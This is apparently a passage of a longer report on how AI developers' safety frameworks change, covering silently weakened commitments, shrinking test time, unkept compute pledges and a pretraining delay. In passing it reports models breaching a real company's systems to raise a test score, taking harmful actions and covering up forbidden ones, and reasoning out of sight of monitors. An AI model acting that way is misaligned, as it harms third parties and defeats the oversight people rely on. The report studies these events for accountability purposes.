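*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with whatever each company said about its revisions. Five of the twelve have published only one version, so the evidence on change comes from the other seven: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Elon Musk's xAI. When these companies changed an existing commitment, they usually weakened it, often without clearly saying so.

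### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu counted as a commitment any statement that bound a company to a practice, whether the wording was strong ("must") or weak ("may"). Zhu compared consecutive versions of each framework. For every commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for a passage on the same subject in the newer one and recorded whether the commitment had stayed the same, become stronger, become weaker, disappeared or moved. A commitment had "moved" if it survived only in a separate document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu then searched the newer version for additions. The twelve pairs of versions contained 710 commitments.

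Zhu counted a change in wording as material only if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but materially weakened that commitment in its 2026 version by changing the interval to at least every twelve months. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker.

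Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about each change. In an announced change, the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, and says which way it moved. In a partially announced change, the account points to the commitment or group but leaves out the direction or substance. Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader would know that the timing had changed but not that reviews had become rarer. In a silent change, the account doesn't mention even the group. This gives two rates of silence:

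strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies fully announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The share not fully announced (the strict rate) is therefore 252/392, or 64 percent, and the share left out entirely (the lenient rate) is 118/392, or 30 percent. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

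### Which way the commitments moved

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The table gives Zhu's counts for each revision, with xAI's four revisions combined.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
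| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to second | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, first version to second | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

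The share of weakened commitments stays between 67 and 78 percent whichever company is left out, so no single company produced this result. The rule about mixed changes doesn't explain it either, because the share is still 70 percent without those changes.

The result depends on excluding additions. The companies added 173 commitments, and if every one counted as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened something would fall to 48 percent. That would overstate the strengthening, since a new commitment can be as weak as a promise to consider something. Still, a framework that drops some old commitments can require more overall because of the ones it adds.

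Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Meta's revision, from the same month, was fairly balanced in its changes to existing commitments and added 57 new ones. These counts give every commitment equal weight, so it is a matter of judgement whether Meta's additions make up for one change to its release rule. Meta had previously promised not to release a model outside the company if tests showed that it would significantly help someone bring about a catastrophe. It now allows release if it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Meta's changelog lists the change as "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

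Even a much higher share of weakened commitments would not show that developers reduce their safety effort after publishing a framework. A company can't weaken a framework it has never published, so every weakening follows that milestone, whatever caused it. Early commitments may also have been too ambitious or badly drafted, in which case later versions would tend to weaken them. Zhu notes that no theory predicts equal numbers of changes in each direction, and the study has no comparison with rules in other industries. Changes in wording also may not reflect changes in effort, because a company can weaken a commitment without reassigning any engineers, or cut the team while keeping the commitment.

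### Who did the coding

One of Anthropic's Claude models first coded the commitments, and Zhu then examined 244 of the 710 codings individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Models later repeated all the coding three times, and fresh copies recoded the 249 disputed commitments without seeing the earlier answers. No person other than Zhu coded the commitments independently, and all the models came from Anthropic, whose own framework was in the study. The codings don't obviously favour Anthropic, since its version 3.0 has more weakened commitments than any other revision.

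Two more Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which direction it went, but much less on whether the company had announced it. Agreement on that question was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partially announced.

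The lenient rate is the least reliable number. It fell from 53 percent to 30 after Zhu re-examined the disputed codings and moved dozens of changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 percent to 64, though counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers it to 49 percent.

### What the companies left out

Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu found a gap in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, though some of these comparisons involve very few commitments. OpenAI's second version, for instance, strengthened only two. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 has the widest gap. In its account, the company fully announced none of the six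 weakenings but announced eight of the ten strengthenings.

On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33 percent against 30. So companies mentioned the general area of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to say how the weakened commitment had changed.

Google DeepMind, for example, made its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less specific. Version 2.0 described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and version 3.0 says only "from historical rates". The announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions. Outsiders could have compared the actual pace of progress with the old figure, but the new wording gives them no figure to use.

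Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already noticed similar changes in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the scoring, and both lost marks. Google DeepMind changed "will" to "may" in its commitment to update its case for a model's safety after further testing, and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI had committed to outside tests of its safeguards in its draft, but in the later version it said only that it might give outside testers fuller copies of what it published.

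Stelling and colleagues warned that a company might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its public document. They complained that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. They cited Anthropic's version 3.0 as a better example because the company had explained its reasons at length.

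Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but Zhu counted 58 of the 86 material changes as silent on the strict reading. The account didn't mention 27 of the changes at all, including the end of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. That promise directly concerned later safety work, so its end was relevant to whether Anthropic was preparing for the next dangers.

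Readers seem to learn more about a revision from a list of changes than from a long explanation. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more separate items tended to omit fewer changes, while length mattered less, although eight cases are only weak evidence of a pattern. The most complete account is a redline, a copy of the revised document with every change marked. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, two of which Anthropic's written notes did not fully describe.

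### Structural secrecy and decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the first, *structural secrecy*, to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a large organisation, specialists each see their own part of the work, and nobody sees everything that has changed. In an AI company, the security staff might edit one passage of a framework and the evaluation staff another, and whoever writes the changelog would describe the broad aims of the revision without knowing about every edit. The changelog would then omit some changes, but it should be as likely to omit a strengthening as a weakening.

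The second explanation is *decoupling*, in which an organisation keeps the formal structure it shows to outsiders separate from what it does day to day. It would tend to advertise new commitments and say little about the ones it loosens. Zhu thinks structural secrecy fits the vagueness of the accounts, while decoupling fits the difference in how weakenings and strengthenings are reported. Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of concealment, and notes that changelog writers may just be enthusiastic about what they have added.

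The case for decoupling is weaker than the case for structural secrecy, because it depends on a gap that nearly disappears under the lenient reading and on the distinction that the coders found hardest to draw. If decoupling is the right explanation, though, it differs from easing off, because the published framework may never have had much influence on the company's work, and there would be no drop in effort to find. Telling decoupling from easing off requires evidence about what companies did as well as what they wrote.

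### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Zhu counted 30 weakened commitments and only two strengthened ones, the most lopsided result for any large revision. Despite that count, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on *AI Lab Watch*, a blog critical of AI companies' safety plans, called the new version "totally inadequate" but "clearly better" than the old one, partly because it gave real attention to the danger from misaligned models used inside the company. The old framework had a single sentence on alignment.

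The most disputed change was a clause on rivals in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI disclosed the clause in the changelog and in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time.

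These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but they don't set a fixed minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale of protection and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, because anyone with bad intentions would already be using the rival's model. A third company that then compared itself with OpenAI would find a lower standard than before. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also measured some risks or requirements against what other companies had done, and warned that one company's retreat could lower the standard for the rest.

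If OpenAI cut safeguards under this clause, it would be responding to a rival's behaviour, so the cut would not count as easing off. OpenAI would also have to announce the cut, which makes the clause easier to monitor than some less-noticed changes.

Zhu found several changes that OpenAI's twelve-item changelog left out. Under a new footnote, a model adapted from one below the danger threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. OpenAI had also promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but it now promises to work with outside testers when it decides that a release warrants it. Stelling and colleagues noticed that the framework had also lost the dedicated workstream, set up in the first version, to identify new kinds of risk as they emerged. Of the twelve frameworks in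 their study, only Meta's committed the company to look for new risks after releasing a model.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and the harder Critical, which is also unfinished. For High, the framework lists required security practices and gives many examples of safeguards. For Critical, where a model could create entirely new routes to severe harm, it requires safeguards during development, but OpenAI writes that it expects to update the document before any model reaches that threshold. Anthropic had left ASL-4 unfinished in much the same way. OpenAI put off the details in the same document that described the lower level, which suggests that it did so because the later work was hard to specify rather than because success had made it complacent.

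In February 2026, a dispute arose over the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release.

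### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI set a numerical limit and released a model that exceeded it within about a week. Its framework of 20 August 2025 used a test called MASK to judge the risk of losing control of a model. MASK first asks the model a plain question to find out what it believes, then asks again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. xAI said it would accept a model for release if it lied on fewer than half of the questions.

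On 26 August, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a new coding model. xAI suggested that this might be partly due to its safety training, which taught the model to answer any request that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI argued that the result raised no serious concern because the company didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also said the model was weaker than its predecessor, Grok 4, on tests of dangerous knowledge.

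xAI's framework contained no exception for coding models, and Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the release violated it. Gallagher adds that a model that writes and runs code may pose a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot.

Later models scored just under the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists that model's dishonesty rate as 47 percent, or 63 percent when it answers without reasoning first, and Gallagher gives 49 percent for Grok 4.1 Thinking. The two results under the limit are consistent with a company doing only enough work to pass, but they are too few to establish a pattern, and xAI may not have adjusted anything to reach them.

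A lower score might not have made the models much safer. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues goals of its own. A model with such goals might also recognise the test and answer honestly. In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable. Zhu found no public explanation for the change.

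xAI's framework probably had little influence on its releases from the start, as decoupling would predict. Easing off seems less likely, because six days is very little time for a milestone to change how a company works, and xAI must have done most of the work on the model before it published the framework. For anyone who treats a published framework as a safety milestone, its lack of influence is a more basic problem than complacency.

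### Promises to the White House

Many companies made promises to the US government before most of them had safety frameworks. Seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting their weights and paying outsiders to report flaws. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

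The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, Anthropic had 80 and Apple scored lowest with 13. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, and none got full marks. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have acted. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company that protects its weights well has good reason not to describe how.

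Some high scores also overstate what companies did. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of the 16 didn't make models that produce either, so they had kept the promise without doing anything.

The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight about 45. That differs from Responsible Care, where the more polluting chemical companies tended to join. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the commitments asked for. If so, much of that group's score reflects its practices before signing. Because the study scored each company only once, it can't show whether any of them put in more or less effort after signing. To find out, someone would have to score the same companies repeatedly, along with some that never signed.

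### What the law requires when a framework changes

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues note that companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year, to describe how and why they changed them, and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

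Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong thing. A justification tells readers why a company revised its framework, but they also need to know which promises it changed. A company could satisfy either set of rules by saying only that it had made its safeguard requirements more flexible, leaving readers to find the specific changes. So far, the rules have not obviously made revisions more open. The strict rate of silence was 60 percent in three revisions before the Californian law took effect and 67 percent in five afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

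A legal minimum can also become the standard that developers aim for. Microsoft moved its reviews from every six months to every twelve, the longest interval the EU code allows, and said it was aligning the schedule with its regulatory obligations. It had promised more than the code required and appears to have cut back to the minimum.

Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline would automatically satisfy the requirement, and Anthropic already produces one for most of its revisions. But a redline marks trivial edits as well as important ones and doesn't show the direction of a change, so a company could comply and still leave readers with a lot of work. Readers also need the old text. Anthropic's separate legal compliance document has a changelog covering four versions, but the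 company has withdrawn the first three from its site, so nobody can check the changelog against them.

Separate compliance documents could leave a bigger gap. Gallagher says that Anthropic wrote a much thinner document to satisfy the Californian law instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says that it, not the Preparedness Framework, is the company's official framework under that law. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. The legal duty to explain revisions therefore seems to apply to the compliance documents, while the more demanding promises are in documents that the companies can change as they like. A duty to list every change would have to cover both kinds of document, or it would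 miss the commitments that matter most for later safety work.

A duty to announce every weakened commitment might also make companies more cautious about what they promise. Weitzman's factory managers held back output to avoid harder targets, and companies would have a similar reason to write fewer commitments, or ones so vague that they never need weakening. Regulators could reduce this temptation by also requiring minimum contents for a framework. A complete list of changes would at least let outsiders check whether each commitment was weakened before or after a milestone, as they could for ASL-4 using the dates of Anthropic's revisions.

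## Testing time, staff and computing power: measures of effort itself

Published promises are a poor guide to how much safety work a company does. The best evidence of reduced effort would be monthly figures for the people, money and computing power that a developer put into preparing for more dangerous models. Developers rarely publish such figures, so outsiders mostly rely on company announcements, the safety reports that accompany new models, and leaks about testing schedules.

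### From months of testing to days

OpenAI gave safety testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Two years later it sometimes gave them less than a week with a new model, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI was putting fewer resources into testing, which had become less thorough.

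OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation could explain part of the drop, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But people find some problems only after working with a model for a long time. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered two months into testing.

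Testing time per model can also fall much faster than total testing time. Suppose a company releases one major model in a year and tests it for 26 weeks. Later it releases 12 models a year and tests each for two weeks. Testing time per model has fallen by 92 percent, but total testing time has fallen only from 26 weeks a year to 24. The public may still be worse off, because a two-week test might miss a fault that takes two months to notice.

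OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, between the two dates that the Financial Times compared, so the drop in testing time is consistent with OpenAI reducing its effort after that milestone. But two observations two years apart can't show when the drop began, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) links it to the race between developers.

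Outside testers were still short of time in July 2026. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, an Axios article, reports that some said they had only days to study a model, down from weeks. Several groups often share one connection to the model and reach its usage limit before they can finish a large test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily and testers "have to stay on your good side" to keep it. That makes it hard for testers to demand more time.

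Good tests are also getting more expensive. EquiStamp was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

Testing time is a fairly good measure of how much a launch schedule squeezes safety work. It is a weaker measure of whether developers ease off in preparing for later models, because most of this testing concerns the model about to be released. A company might also move its tests earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. A developer that tested earlier for this reason might leave less time for testing just before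 release and still do more testing overall.

### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Few developers have made such a specific promise about safety resources, and this one covered the later, harder work that would suffer if a developer eased off after an early milestone.

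The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* says that Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders over safety strategy. Leike also wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. That month, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the promised share.

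The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so it was less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, for example, the team's share would have been 20. If the company then used 2,000 units over the next four years, the team would have received 1 percent of that total, even if OpenAI had kept its promise. A promise of 20 percent of each year's computing power would have given the team more as the company's total grew.

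The failed pledge is strong evidence that OpenAI gave this work less than it had promised, but weak evidence that it eased off after reaching a milestone. If Fortune's sources were right, the team never got as much computing power as it was promised, so there was no high level of effort for a milestone to reduce. OpenAI also made the pledge five months before it published its first framework. The failure looks more like decoupling between what the company promised and what it did.

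### Counting people when AI does much of the work

Figures on safety staff are scarce, and most cover only one part of a company. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Anthropic was hiring analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Job advertisements show that a company wants more people in one area, but not how many it hires, how many others leave, or whether the new staff will work on current products or prepare for later models.

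By that November, Anthropic had moved more than 100 technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report cited in AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026). If 100 people did this work for six weeks, they would put in 600 weeks of labour, or about 12 years of work for one person. That is a substantial increase, but how much it matters depends on how many people already worked on safety and how long the reassigned staff stay.

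Headcount is also becoming a less reliable measure because AI agents now do much of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. At that ratio, a safety team that shrank from 50 people to 40 could still do far more work than it did before agents arrived.

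But people still need to check what agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. This matters a great deal for safety work, which often depends on someone noticing that a result looks wrong. A team could run many more tests than before but examine each one less carefully. To measure its effort, outsiders would need to know how many hours people spent reviewing results, as well as how many staff and agents the team had.

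### What companies publish about their tests

Safety reports are easier to compare than staffing because companies publish them. In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined what eight developers had disclosed about their tests for biological risk (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*). Anthropic had substantially expanded this work and described ten tests for Claude Opus 4, the first model it released with ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI described four tests for its o3 and o4-mini models, in a section that appeared much shorter than those for its earlier models. Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed even less, and Ho and Berg found no disclosures from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

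The number of tests is a poor measure of the work behind them. About 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's were sets of questions that a computer could mark. These take little effort to repeat, and models had already reached high scores on most of the public ones. A laboratory trial with human participants takes far more effort but would also count as one test.

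Companies have published some safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. When a report is missing, the company may have done no tests, or it may have tested the model and kept the results private. Ho and Berg note that developers have good reason to withhold details that could help someone make a weapon, but doubt that this explains all the gaps.

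The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure of openness compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025.

The decline in average scores is better evidence that outsiders are finding it harder to check developers' claims than that developers improved their scores and then did less safety work. The averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers changed many of the questions for the 2025 edition and added companies that disclosed little, including xAI. Many of the questions also concern subjects such as training data and how people use the models, so a company could lose points on those while doing more safety work.

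### A six-week delay

The strongest evidence of rising effort comes from the second half of 2026, after several AI models had broken into real computer systems. In July, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced his company to pause training.

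Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own that month. It attributed them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to poor operational security and two alignment problems, including its models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It also described changes it had made in the following month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted companies to use the extra time to install serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing".

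In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

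This is clearly later safety work, since Anthropic was preparing for a model it had not yet trained. Like the jailbreak-finding system that the company finished in October, it is evidence against a lasting drop in effort after ASL-3, although effort could have fallen temporarily in between.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If its researchers find better training methods in that time, the model they start in January will benefit and may recover most of the lost time.

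Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic could lose part of its lead over its rivals even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Neither figure measures safety effort, which depends on what staff do with the six weeks. If they make the model's weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been useful even if it slows AI progress by only three days.

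A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs and presented it as a safety measure. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 staff also makes this less likely, since it would have little reason to reassign them if there were no extra work to do. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the standard it wants to meet and the results of its work before pretraining begins.

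Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that, if Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence. They explain that researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

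Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. That is a fair criticism of how much protection the wait provides, but the wait is still a restriction that Anthropic didn't have when it completed ASL-3.

### Is the interpretability shift a retreat?

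Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Anthropic's team spent years on the ambitious version of this task, trying to break a neural network into understandable parts and work out how they combine to produce its behaviour. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

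The team has reduced its effort on its hardest and most distant goal. Lindsey's reasons have little to do with earlier success, although from outside the change could easily look like easing off. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the company needed people who could work out why Claude and other models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

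Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this method was also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If models reason more without writing it out, developers need tools that inspect their internal activity directly.

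The team has made progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for the models it runs. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Even so, a monitor that catches some misbehaviour today may be more useful than a theory that comes after the most dangerous models.

The timing also suggests that completing ASL-3 did not cause Anthropic's change. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress by experiment. The two teams more likely ran into the same technical difficulties, although Anthropic's team may also have learned from DeepMind's.

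The shift therefore looks like better allocation, but today's monitors might fail on a model that learns to hide its intentions from them, and researchers who fully understood the model would be better able to notice. If every leading team concentrates on work that will be useful within 18 months, the deeper methods may not be ready when they are needed. Lindsey's team is continuing some basic research, which reduces this risk. It would be more worrying if the team later cited the success of its monitors as a reason to stop that research too.

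### When more spending buys less protection

A developer can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety budget while safety becomes a smaller part of its work and falls further behind what its models require. Two ratios show how:

safety share = safety spending / total spending

coverage = safety work done / safety work needed

In the invented example below, a company doubles its safety spending while its total spending and the amount of safety work needed both quadruple. One unit of spending pays for one unit of work.

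| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | 100 | 200 |
| Total spending | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Safety share | 10% | 5% |
| Safety work needed | 100 | 400 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |

The work needed is probably growing quickly, partly because models keep getting too good at the easy tests that developers use to argue that the risk is low. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on a part about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79 percent that human experts scored with internet access.

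Once a model can do dangerous things, its developer has to show that its safeguards would stop it. One way is to assume that the model is trying to defeat them and have a red team look for strategies it could use. This takes much more work than scoring a set of test questions, and the red team has to start again when the model or the safeguards change. A safety team that stayed the same size after the model gained dangerous capabilities would do as much work as before but provide less assurance.

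Neither ratio alone is enough to tell whether a company has eased off. In the example, the safety share falls because the company spends much more on everything else, and coverage falls because the problem gets harder. The company has eased off only if it would have spent more than 200 on safety in the second year without completing an earlier milestone. A rising share can mislead too. If a company cut its total spending from 1,000 to 500 and safety spending from 100 to 75, safety's share would rise from 10 to 15 percent even though the company was doing less safety work.

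A company can also improve its coverage by slowing the growth of the safety work it needs to do. Amodei (September 2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow capability growth so that prevention could keep up. In the example, if slower progress held the work needed to 250, the same spending of 200 would cover 80 percent of it instead of 50 percent.

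## Competition, unreachable goals and other explanations for the same record

When Anthropic loosened its plans for higher safety levels in February 2026, rivals were close behind it, security against state attackers looked unachievable, and the US government cared more about competitiveness than about AI safety. Staff had also found faults in the old policy. Any of these could have led the company to promise less, even if it had never completed ASL-3.

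### Four reasons from one company

People at Anthropic stress different reasons for the change. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's announcement also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate". But Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite was mainly about learning from design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation had been apparent for some time.

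Karnofsky says the flaw was that he and others started from the safeguards that would make the risk low, without first working out what a company could achieve. He had expected companies to object to anything unrealistic and to revise their policies freely, but Anthropic's policy proved very difficult to revise.

Karnofsky learned this only partly from experience. He says that when he first promoted such policies, he already thought nobody could protect model weights from state attackers if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway, hoping companies would agree it was desirable and "figure something out" later.

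Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* challenged this account. One wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop its promise to pause. Another objected to treating political will as outside a company's control, arguing that Anthropic could help create it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. If that is right, weak political pressure is partly a result of what developers do and say.

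The explanations also overlap. Karnofsky opposed pausing unilaterally to reach state-level security because rivals would not pause. A company with no rivals could have taken the years it needed, so competition was part of the reason the goal was unreachable.

### A race with no milestones

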